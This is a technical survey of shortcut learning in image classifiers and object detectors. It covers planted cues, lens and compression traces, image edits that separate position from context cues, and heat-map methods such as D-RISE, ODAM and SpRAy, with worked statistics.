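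Researchers sometimes make training images by cutting out objects and pasting them into new scenes. A detector can learn to look for the cut edges. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) tested this with a Faster R-CNN that had to find 11 particular grocery products. The researchers trained it on pasted products, varied how they blended the edges, and tested it on real photographs of kitchens:

| Treatment of the edges in training | mAP |
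|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Blurring | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also changes the lighting | 58.4 |
| Several treatments | 72.4 |
| Several treatments of each scene | 73.7 |

In the last row, each scene appears several times with the same products in the same places and only the edges differ, which teaches the detector to ignore the type of edge. Adding other pasted objects that the detector had to ignore raised mAP to 76.2, probably in part because a cut edge no longer meant a product was there.

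But blending changes more than the edges. *DeePaste* (2021), which fills the seam around a pasted object with generated pixels, notes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object. The 7.8-point gain from the first row to the last is therefore only a rough measure of how much the detector relied on cut edges.

The results for individual products also suggest a shortcut. AP changed by less than 2 points for the four products that already scored above 80 without blending, and rose by between 4 and 24 points for the other seven. As with context, the accidental cue seems to matter most when the object itself is hard to recognise.

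### Traces of the lens and the camera

Some cues are spread over the whole image. Lenses focus colours slightly differently, which in some cameras shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) describes a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph. The network could solve the task by using the separation between green and magenta to locate each patch on the lens.

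To confirm this, the researchers trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the best 10% of images, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta difference raised the error to 0.321. The effect was weak on most images, but it gives networks a cue to absolute position that is independent of padding. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) also found that a network trained to locate patches was particularly sensitive to this colour error, though much of its accuracy didn't depend on colour.

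Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of cameras and image processing in the features of 47 networks of the kind used as backbones, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. For some networks trained on images and text, a linear probe on the features distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy. Even with 95% of each image hidden, the probe identified which of nine makers produced the camera with over 20% accuracy for every network trained this way, and over 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

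To test whether these traces affect decisions, Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. Accuracy depended on whether the images processed the same way as the test image came from its class or from other classes. Their experiments suggest that networks trained on images and text are the most sensitive to these traces because their training lacks strong data augmentation. The tests covered only classification and retrieval, so they did not measure how much the traces affect detectors.

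### Planting a cue on purpose

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers add a mark to the training images so that the mark predicts the label. They then test the network on images with the mark on the right class, the mark on the wrong class, and no mark.

Reversing the mark can reveal reliance that removing it would hide. Suppose the object contributes 2 to the logit of the correct class, and the mark adds 3 when it matches the class and subtracts 3 when it doesn't:

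| Mark in the test image | Logit | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the class | 5 | 0.99 |
| Absent | 2 | 0.88 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.27 |

The network is right in the first two cases, so accuracy falls only when the mark is reversed.

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) ran all three tests on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide. They trained networks to tell apart the two classes in each of the 45 possible pairs. The local mark was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global mark was a faint noise mask that covered the whole picture, with a different mask for each class.

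Only 30% of the training images had a mark. Even so, both deep networks tested, ResNet-56 and VGG-11, had very high accuracy when the mark matched the class and low accuracy when it was reversed. This held for both marks, although the paper shows the accuracies only in charts. The networks had to learn something about the objects to classify the unmarked 70%, but a misleading mark could still override what they had learned.

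Dagaev and colleagues give exact figures for another planted cue, in which the colour of a handwritten digit indicated which digit it was. They compared ResNet-56 with a single fully connected layer:

| Training and test images | Fully connected layer | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary test | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured training, coloured test | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured training, ordinary test | 61.7% | 38.4% |

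The convolutional network lost far more accuracy than the fully connected layer when the colour cue disappeared. Colour looks the same wherever it appears, so a network with shared weights can learn it easily.

Müller and colleagues compared colour and location as cues by adding a dot to CIFAR-10 images. The dot's colour indicated the class in one version, and its location did in the other. A ResNet-18 trained without dots reached 75.1% accuracy on clean test images. Accuracy fell to 28.5% after training with the colour cue and to 41.9% after training with the location cue. A convolutional network had again learned to use absolute position, as in the test with the red and green squares.

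### Perceptrons, convolutions and transformers

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist entirely of fully connected layers, on a cue of this type. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, in a different place for each class. They trained the networks and tested each with and without the patches.

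Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patches and much lower without them for all three kinds of network. On all four datasets, accuracy fell most for the transformers, less for the MLPs and least for the convolutional networks. The paper gives the size of the drops only in charts.

A higher learning rate (larger steps in training) and longer training both made the drop bigger. Suhail and Sethi explain that fast training favours patterns that are easy to learn. Learning rate may also affect other comparisons. Dagaev and colleagues thought that ResNet-56 was more susceptible than VGG-11 because some of its connections skip layers. But they started ResNet-56 at a learning rate of 0.1 and VGG-11 at 0.01, which could explain the difference instead.

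Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, also tested transformers without position encodings. The main text reports that these relied on the patch much less than ordinary transformers did and came close to the convolutional networks, but the summary contradicts this and singles them out as especially prone to shortcuts.

The main text's version is easier to explain. If the white patch fills exactly one token, a transformer without position encodings receives the same white token for every class. It could still infer the patch's location if the patch straddled several tokens and was split among them differently depending on where it was. The summary might instead refer to a second cue in the same paper, a change of brightness in part of the image, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

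The MLP result fits the formulas for the two heads. It suggests that a fully connected detection head, like the first YOLO's, would learn to use a mark at a fixed place more easily than a convolutional head would. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the head, because the MLPs had no convolutional layers, while YOLO's head receives features from a convolutional backbone.

The way Suhail and colleagues measure reliance also makes the ranking uncertain. They subtract accuracy without the patch from accuracy with it. Suppose that, after ordinary training, a convolutional network would reach 80% on clean images and a transformer 60%. If both also learn the patch and lose no ability to recognise objects, both score 100% with it. The differences are then 20 and 40 points, so the transformer seems twice as reliant. Comparing each network with a copy trained without the patch, as Müller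 and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### From small pictures to detectors

A detector's training limits what a mark in the corner can do, because most regions of a marked image contain no object. Suppose 5% of training images show one horse each, in any of 400 cells with equal probability. A fifth of the horse images have a tag, and no other images do. The probability of a horse in a given cell is then:

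```
with the tag:      1/400                  = 0.25%
without the tag:   (0.04/0.99) × (1/400)  = 0.01%
```

The tag multiplies the odds of a horse by about 25, but an empty cell still gets a score of only 0.25%, so a detector that has learned these rates wouldn't report a horse on bare grass because of the tag. But if an unclear animal would score 20% as a horse without the tag, the tag raises its odds from 0.25 to about 6.2 and its score to 86%. A corner mark could therefore make the detector label a cow as a horse. A whole-image classifier has no empty cells with such low scores, so planted-cue experiments on classifiers probably overstate how often a detector would report objects that aren't there.

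Learning to place boxes gives similar protection, since a tag in the corner doesn't help the detector locate the horse. But training on boxes can strengthen the detector's reliance on measuring marks and cut edges, because these do show where the object is.

Whether a detector can use a mark as a cue also depends on the mark's distance from the object. In an image 32 pixels wide, the two are always close. In a large photograph, the mark may lie outside the receptive field of a convolutional detector's score, though YOLO's fully connected layers and DETR's attention can use a mark anywhere in the image.

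The networks in the architecture comparison were also trained on small datasets, and *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) found that shortcuts are especially common in simpler vision transformers and on small datasets. Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained on far more images. Pretraining may help, and it may be why the deep network ignored the horse tag, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. The grocery detector had already been trained on COCO, and it still did worse when its new training images had untreated edges.

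## Which changes to an image reveal the cue a detector used?

An accidental mark is the easiest cue to test because researchers can add or erase it without changing the rest of the image. Position and context are harder to separate, since moving an object within a photograph also changes its surroundings. Researchers can separate them by making several different edits to the same image, because a detector that relies on position would produce a different set of results from one that relies on context.

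### Five edits and their predictions

For each object in a test set, record the score that the detector gives to the correct class. Then edit the image, run the detector again and compare the scores:

| Edit | Only local evidence | Position shortcut | Context shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the object alone | No change | Score depends on the new place in the frame | Score depends on the new surroundings |
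| Move the frame over a larger picture | No change | Score changes | No change |
| Replace the background | No change | No change | Score changes |
| Remove the object | No detection there | Slightly higher scores where the class is common | Detections can remain in scenes that suggest the class |
| Use a blank image | Same low score everywhere | Scores differ between places | Same low score everywhere |

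Moving only the object can show that something besides local evidence affects detection, but it can't identify that factor. A padding fault like the traffic-light detector's blind band gives the same results as a learned position shortcut, so these edits can reveal a dependence on position but not its cause.

### Moving the object or the frame

Researchers can move an object without its background by cutting it out along its outline, filling the hole and pasting the object elsewhere in the same image. Zlotnikov and colleagues filled the hole with an inpainting network, which replaces a missing region with plausible content. They moved an object only if there was enough room on one side and it wouldn't overlap another marked object. These rules prevent the common errors of cutting objects off at the frame and making them cover each other. But only 1,355 of the 4,952 images met the rules, probably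 those with smaller objects and emptier scenes.

If a detector's score for an object falls after the object is cut out and pasted elsewhere in the same image, the cause could be the new position, the new surroundings, the pasted edges or the filled hole. If the score stays the same, the detector probably relies on neither position nor context for that object, unless two effects cancel.

We can instead move the frame by cropping a picture larger than the detector's input in two places. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide, we can take one 640-pixel-wide crop from the left end and another from the right. An object 500 pixels from the left edge of the picture is then 500 pixels from the left edge of the first crop and 140 pixels from the left edge of the second, with the same meadow around it.

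However, the two crops share only 280 pixels of width. If the farmer is in the left part of the picture, he is visible in the first crop but not the second, so a context shortcut could also change the score. Smaller shifts fix this, as do pictures in which the parts that enter and leave the frame show little besides the same meadow. The object also needs a margin on every side in both crops so that the frame doesn't cut it off.

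The black canvas that Manfredi and Wang used keeps the whole image in view and works well for one-pixel shifts. A 200-pixel shift needs a wide black bar, which is unlike the training images and adds a sharp edge near the object.

Both crops should be the same size. Most detectors rescale their input to a standard size, so a larger crop or canvas makes the object smaller. In ContextShift, shrinking an object caused far more misses than moving it did.

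Shifting an image by even one pixel can change a detector's score because of subsampling, so any test of position has a baseline level of noise. Shifting the frame by a multiple of the detector's largest stride, often 32 pixels, reduces this noise by keeping the object aligned with the sampling grid in the same way. Averaging the score over several small offsets at each position also reduces it.

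### Seals in offices and on beaches

Background replacement keeps the object's pixels and its position in the frame. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues tried it on a YOLOv9 detector they had trained to find harbour seals in drone images from Glacier Bay, Alaska. For 44 images, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create 15 kinds of background and pasted the original seals onto each.

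The detector lost its detections in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. Going by the paper's percentages, 14 of these were on beaches, 8 on rocks and 7 in winter scenes, while offices and cities caused almost none. If the detector were relying on context, it should fail more often in offices than on rocky shores, because an office looks much less like Glacier Bay. More likely, sand, rocks and snow make the seal's outline harder to see. A new background can therefore weaken local evidence even when the object's pixels are unchanged.

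The test probably underestimates how much the detector relies on context. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used only the 44 of their 76 test images in which the detector had found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. The excluded images may include hard-to-see seals, for which context probably mattered most. A better test would include every marked object and group the results by the detector's original confidence.

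Researchers also need to decide what counts as an unusual scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* labels an object "out of context" if its location doesn't suit the scene, its size doesn't, or it is unlikely to appear with the other objects there. A giant cow in a meadow and a normal-sized cow in a kitchen could both get this label, but the first tests whether a detector relies on size and the second tests whether it relies on setting, so researchers should report the results separately.

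Any background swap can increase misses, so the test needs a control. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted backgrounds by how closely the spelling of the scene's name resembled the object's name, which should have nothing to do with vision. Misses rose by 40% to 126%, depending on the detector, but showed no trend along this scale. The rise includes both damage from pasting and the effect of scenes that don't fit the object. The lack of a trend suggests that sorting scenes doesn't by itself produce the pattern they found when they sorted by NPMI.

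### Removing the object

Removing an object from an image tests whether the rest of the image is enough for the detector to report that object. *Seeing What Is Not There* (2017) traces the idea to Torralba's "Context Challenge", the task of detecting an object from its context alone.

When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector reported no seal in 36 of the 44 images. They conclude that it relies on the seals' shape rather than the wider scene. The result shows that the scene alone is seldom enough for a detection, but a detector that needs both a seal and ice would also report nothing when the seal is gone. Only the background test can show whether the ice is necessary.

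The paper gives an average confidence of 0.108 for the eight images that still had detections, which can't be right if the threshold was still 0.40. The figure may be an average over all 44 images, counting those without a detection as zero. In that case, the eight images averaged about 0.59, so the detector was still fairly confident in the remaining detections.

Those detections could come from a context shortcut, but the generator may instead have drawn something that looks like a seal, or the image may contain another seal that was never erased because it originally scored below the threshold. *OmniPaint* (2025) proposes a score that penalises object-like shapes in the filled area, which could help researchers discard edits where the generator drew one. Inspecting the few images where a detection remains would also help.

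A further test tried to replace seals with boats. The generator drew a plausible boat in 20 images, and the detector called it a seal in ten of them. In the other 24, the generator erased the seal without drawing a boat, and the published totals imply that the detector still reported a seal in eight (33%), compared with 18% when the generator was told to fill in ice or water. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the result depends on how the generator fills the gap.

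Researchers can also keep the object and remove another that usually appears with it. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) did this for classifiers and segmentation networks, using an inpainting network to fill the gaps. *What Do They See?* (2026) tests driving models on copies of a street scene, one for each object in it, with only that object removed by a newer image generator. The same images could be used to test detectors. Erasing a snowboarder this way would leave no grey silhouette, unlike the masks that Nemes and Jordan used.

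### A blank image

The blank-image test needs no image editing. It runs the detector on uniform images in several shades of grey and maps the scores for each class before any threshold is applied. If the scores are higher where the class was common in training, the detector has probably learned a position prior. A narrow band along one border suggests a padding fault. In DETR, the scores belong to object queries instead of cells, so the map shows each query's score at the centre of its box.

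Equal scores across a blank image don't rule out a position shortcut. The fully connected head in the four-cell example would give every cell of a blank image the same low score, yet it missed every cow in cell 4. Moving the frame would reveal this shortcut because that test uses an image containing an object.

### Traces of the editing

Image generators make realistic-looking edits, but a detector may respond to changes that people don't notice. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that inpainting with latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, redraws the entire picture and slightly changes pixels far from the edit. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area avoids this.

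Generators can also introduce visible faults. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) describes blurry transitions around the object and extra background objects that the generator added because of what was in the foreground. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues generated their backgrounds on an empty canvas before adding the seals, so the seals couldn't influence the backgrounds. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tries two ways to reduce differences in sharpness between edited and original areas: blurring, and a second pass through a generator.

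The best protection against editing artifacts is a sham edit, which applies the same process without changing the cue. For a moved object, this means cutting it out and pasting it back in its original place. For a removed object, it means erasing and refilling an empty patch of background of the same size. Any change in the score is then due to the editing itself. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) provides a similar check for 372 objects that a generator had redrawn in driving scenes. A detector's scores for these objects fell modestly, so a fall of that size in another experiment would not be evidence of a shortcut.

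Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, ran other controls on Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a written description of what to find. They gave it the description "object on the street" and added different things to road scenes:

| Added to the road | Detected |
|---|---|
| Plain white oval | 175 of 179 |
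| Plain grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch copied from elsewhere on the road | 1 of 16 |
| Inpainted patch with no object in it | 0 of 21 |

The last two rows suggest that pasted edges and generated pixels aren't enough for a detection. The samples are small, though. If the true detection rate for empty patches were 13%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no detections in 21 patches. The ovals are harder to interpret, because a white oval on a road is arguably an object.

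### Position and context in one experiment

To measure both cues together, we need the same object in all four combinations of usual and unusual position and scene. For example, we can paste a cow into a large picture of a meadow and a large picture of a beach, then crop each picture twice, once with the cow in its usual part of the frame and once with it near the edge. Since the cow is pasted in all four images, the harm from pasting cancels out when we compare them, if it is about the same in each.

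The logits in this example are invented:

| | Usual place | Unusual place | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scene | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Unusual scene | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Context effect | 2.0 | 2.0 | |

```
position effect = average of (3.0 − 2.6) and (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.4
context effect  = average of (3.0 − 1.0) and (2.6 − 0.6) = 2.0
interaction     = (3.0 − 2.6) − (1.0 − 0.6)              = 0
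```

An unusual place divides the odds of "cow" by e^0.4, or 1.5, and an unusual scene divides them by e^2, or 7.4. The interaction is the difference between the position effects in the two scenes. It is zero here, so neither cue's effect depends on the other. Bayes' rule gives this result when position and scene are independent pieces of evidence, because their contributions to the logit then add.

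Changing only the last logit produces an interaction:

| Logit when both are unusual | Position effect in the usual scene | Position effect in the unusual scene | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With a logit of −0.6, an unusual position in a meadow has little effect on the detector, but the detector does much worse when the scene is wrong too. With a logit of 1.0, position matters only in the meadow. A detector could learn such a rule for boats, for example, if it scores them higher when they are low in the frame in scenes with water, but position has no effect on their score in other scenes.

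Probabilities can make separate effects look like an interaction. The four original logits correspond to scores of 0.953, 0.931, 0.731 and 0.646. The unusual position lowers the score by 0.022 in the meadow and 0.085 on the beach, although it lowers the logit by 0.4 in both. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector misses only the cow in the unusual position on the beach, so position seems irrelevant in the meadow. At a threshold of 0.5, it finds all four cows, so neither position nor scene seems to matter. Researchers should therefore calculate interactions from logits, or from ln(p/(1−p)) if the detector gives only a probability p.

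Mütze and colleagues' study of generated objects on roads shows why position and scene need to vary separately. They first replaced one object in each of 179 street scenes. Detectors tended to miss objects in the same scenes across four versions of the dataset, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. But the object's position within each scene never changed, so the difficulty could come from the scene or the position.

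They then inserted objects into individual scenes, at about 2,000 places on each road. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain areas, even when every object was a robot. The authors conclude that location matters more than the kind of object. However, these areas differed from scene to scene, whereas a simple position prior would put them in the same part of the frame every time.

An interaction between position and scene could explain this, but so could poor contrast on some parts of the road. Every box was 100 by 130 pixels, so objects far down the road were probably too large for the scene. The generator needed a frame of 512 pixels around each object, so the test left out places close to the image border.

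Moving the frame over the same street would help identify what causes a blind area. If the blind area stays on the same patch of asphalt, the cause is in the scene. If it stays at the same place in the frame, the cause is absolute position. If scene and position interact, the blind area could change shape or disappear.

### What to record

For each marked object, researchers can save the highest score for the correct class among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, before applying the confidence threshold. They can then measure recall at a range of thresholds, as Zlotnikov and colleagues did from 0.01 to 0.50. If recall returns to normal as the threshold falls, the edit mainly lowered confidence. Objects without any such box have no meaningful logit, so it is better to leave them out of the average and report their share separately.

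Save the boxes from before the detector deletes duplicates, too, to check for the chain reactions that Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected.

Misses and false alarms should be counted separately. If misses rise while false alarms stay steady, the detector is overlooking objects. If both rise, it may be confusing one class with another, and checking the highest score for any class at the same place will help to show this. After a background swap, it also helps to run the detector on the new background without the object. The seal detector reported seals among clouds and studio equipment, and those errors don't show whether it can still detect real seals.

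Studies should also report results for the edited object separately from results for the whole image. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved one object per image, Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 40.7% for the moved objects but by 8.2% for all objects, because most objects had not moved. The first figure is better for identifying the cue, and the second measures the effect on the whole output.

Results by class and size matter too, because an average can hide opposite effects. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) measured the effect of object size in image retrieval, the task of finding similar images. When only the object was visible, ten networks kept on average about 20% of their performance for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. The effect may be stronger or weaker in detectors, but a test with mostly large objects could easily miss a dependence on context.

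### Pairing and sample size

Comparing two versions of the same image keeps differences between objects from affecting the result. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects in their original positions and 880 after they are moved, losing 35 that it had found and gaining 15 that it had missed. The detection rate drops by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points. If each condition used 1,000 different objects, the same detection rates would give an interval of −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. The paired comparison is more precise because it depends only on the 50 objects whose result changed.

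Edits of the same photograph are not independent observations. The 660 seal composites came from 44 images, so one hard-to-see seal could account for up to 15 of the 42 losses. A bootstrap handles this by repeatedly drawing 44 photographs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping all versions of each photograph together. The spread of the results across draws gives the uncertainty.

Zlotnikov and colleagues use a simpler formula that assumes the standard deviation of a change equals its mean. This understates the uncertainty when misses are rare, although they call it conservative. If a move causes 5% of objects to become misses and changes nothing else, the standard deviation is about 22 points, more than four times the mean. With 1,355 images, the 95% margin of error is then 1.2 points instead of the 0.3 their formula gives. Their largest effects would probably still exceed the corrected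 margin, but smaller ones might not.

Results by class need far more images. The 1,355 moved objects average about 17 for each of COCO's 80 classes, so one or two objects can decide a class's result. Testing 80 classes at the 5% level would also produce about four significant results by chance, even if position never mattered. Choosing a few classes in advance and collecting hundreds of objects for each is safer.

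Generating the edits adds another source of random variation. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, which makes their images reproducible but gives only one version of each edit. In one case, the detector ignored one of two boats that looked alike and classified the other as a seal with a confidence of 0.45. Generating several versions of each edit and averaging their results before comparing photographs would show how much of an effect comes from the generator.

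## What can heat maps and measurements inside the network show?

Editing an image tests a cue a researcher already suspects. Heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output, can also reveal cues that nobody suspected, such as the source tags on the horse pictures. Measurements inside the network can show what information its features contain. Both methods can suggest a shortcut, but researchers still need to change the cue to confirm it.

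### Which output should the map explain?

A classifier produces one score per class, so a heat map can explain the score for "cow". A detector produces many boxes, each with its own position, class and confidence. *PhaseWin* (2026) points out that these outputs depend on one another and on later processing, such as the removal of duplicates. If a cow's box disappears when we hide the grass, the score may have fallen, the box may have moved, or another box may have replaced it. A heat-map method for detectors therefore needs a way to find the same detection again after the image has changed.

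Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this problem with a method called D-RISE. It needs only the detector's input and output, and has five steps:

1. Choose the detection to explain, which consists of a box and a class.
2. Create thousands of random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, in which every cell is visible with a probability of 0.5. Enlarging the grid smoothly and shifting it at random gives the masks soft edges in different places.
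3. Run the detector on each masked image and compare all its proposed boxes with the chosen detection.
4. Use the similarity of the best match as the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them up.

The similarity is a product:

```
similarity = IoU of the boxes
             × cosine similarity of the class probabilities
             × objectness
```

Objectness is the detector's estimate of whether the box contains an object of any kind. The method leaves it out for detectors that don't output it, such as Faster R-CNN. Because the method multiplies the factors, a box gets a low weight if either its position or its class is wrong. The older RISE method for classifiers uses only the class confidence as the weight, as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes.

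Suppose a Faster R-CNN has detected a sink, and its box covers the basin but not the tap above it. We divide the image into basin, tap and wall, and use three masks:

| Visible regions | IoU | Class similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin and tap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Basin and wall | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Tap and wall | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

```
basin:  0.81 + 0.40 = 1.21
tap:    0.81 + 0.12 = 0.93
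wall:   0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52
```

The tap matters more than the wall, although both are outside the box. The wall has a nonzero value because the basin or the tap is visible whenever the wall is, so only the differences between regions are informative. The sums are comparable because each region is visible in two of the three masks. Random masks show each region equally often only on average, so the method needs many of them. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

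### Taps, ski poles and a blue dot

Petsiuk and colleagues found the link between taps and sinks by averaging the heat maps of all detected sinks in COCO. The average map had high values above the bounding box, and they then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. In individual images, ski poles helped the detector find skis, and the surroundings of a television led it to report a microwave.

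D-RISE can also produce a heat map for an object that the detector missed, because the user can specify a box and class that the detector didn't output. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the detector was responding to them even though it didn't report the backpack.

Hiding pixels changes the detector's input, so these maps are better evidence of what the detector uses than a map that only records activations. But each mask hides about half the image, and the resulting pictures are unlike any in the training set, as they are when the background is blacked out.

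To test D-RISE on a known cue, Petsiuk and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 on COCO images with a coloured dot at an upper corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. On ordinary test images, AP fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while the other classes were unaffected. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. When they moved it inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The detector had learned to use the dot for both the class and the box. The D-RISE maps located the dot correctly, but the researchers knew what to look for, and the cue was small and easy to see.

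### Maps from gradients

Gradient-based methods are faster because they don't need thousands of runs. Grad-CAM, a common one for classifiers, measures how much each channel of a feature map affects a class score. It uses one weight per channel for the whole image, so a map meant to explain one person's box highlights everyone in the photograph. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, gave each cell its own weight:

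```
Grad-CAM:  H[i,j] = Σ w[k] · A[i,j,k]        (sum over channels k)
ODAM:      H[i,j] = Σ w[i,j,k] · A[i,j,k]    (sum over channels k)
```

Here A[i,j,k] is the value of channel k in cell (i,j), and both methods set negative totals to zero. ODAM's weight is the gradient of the chosen output, smoothed over neighbouring cells. That output can be a class score or one coordinate of the box, so a single detection can have several maps. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class score depended mostly on the object's central areas, and the box coordinates depended mostly on its extent. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds to produce a map, compared with about three minutes for D-RISE on the same detector.

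They compared the two methods on COCO with FCOS, a one-stage convolutional detector. The first two rows give the area under a curve of the detection's score as pixels disappear or appear, starting with those the map ranks highest:

| Measure | Better if | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing pixels | Lower | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Adding pixels | Higher | 43.35 | 50.33 |
| Strongest point lies inside the box | Higher | 82.6% | 91.9% |
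| Share of the map inside the box | Higher | 17.4% | 73.1% |

The last two measures give higher scores to maps that stay on the object, which is the wrong standard for a detector that relies on context. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same criticism. D-RISE's share inside the box may also be low partly because it gives value to regions with no effect, like the wall in the example. The two methods perform almost equally well when pixels are removed.

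ODAM can also understate the effect of context because it works on a feature map, where each cell contains information from its whole receptive field. If grass raises a cow's score through the features at the cow's cells, ODAM highlights the cow. D-RISE avoids this problem by changing the input pixels.

Zhao and Chan also trained a detector to produce more distinct maps for neighbouring objects. The maps became more concentrated but less accurate, as the score for removing pixels worsened to 74.45 and the score for adding them worsened to 46.66. They attribute this trade-off to context, which a map has to leave out to separate objects well.

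*EIVE* (2026) builds a map for each detection of a DETR-like detector from the cross-attention weights of its object query. These weights show which cells the query draws on, but the encoder has already mixed information between cells, so the object's own features can contain context that the map doesn't show.

*PhaseWin* speeds up the search for a small set of regions that is enough to recover a detection. The usual search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the best, which can take 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests for 100 regions. A region in such a set isn't always necessary. For example, if the basin and tap together are enough to recover a sink, another set without the tap might also work.

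### Grouping the heat maps

Nobody can inspect a heat map for every image in a large dataset, and a shortcut may affect only some images of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps by similarity so that a person needs to inspect only a few groups.

They first compute the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and works backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The shares of all pixels add up to the class score.

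SpRAy then shrinks the maps to the same size and builds a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. A large gap in a sorted list of the graph's eigenvalues indicates how many groups there are. With four completely separate groups, for example, the first four eigenvalues are zero and the fifth is not.

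SpRAy found four groups of heat maps for the older classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also suggested that the deep network used the strips at the edges of aeroplane pictures, a shortcut the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the strips, which strongly changed the network's output.

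*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tries it on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. This example suits the method because only some of the zeros have the cue. If every zero were red, the colour wouldn't create a separate group.

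Petsiuk and colleagues also clustered their detector's maps on COCO and found no suspicious group, though some clusters separated mirror images of the same pattern. This is weak evidence that the detector had no shortcuts. How researchers align the maps affects the result. Centring each map on its object helps to find cues attached to the object, such as measuring marks, but scatters a tag that is always in the corner of the frame. Whole-frame maps keep the tag in place but may form groups based on where the objects are, so it makes sense to try both.

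### Maps that highlight unused cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heat maps on classifiers whose shortcuts they had planted. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

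They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The table gives the visual similarity, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0:

| Method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag not used | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
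| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the normal model. A bright spot on a tag therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

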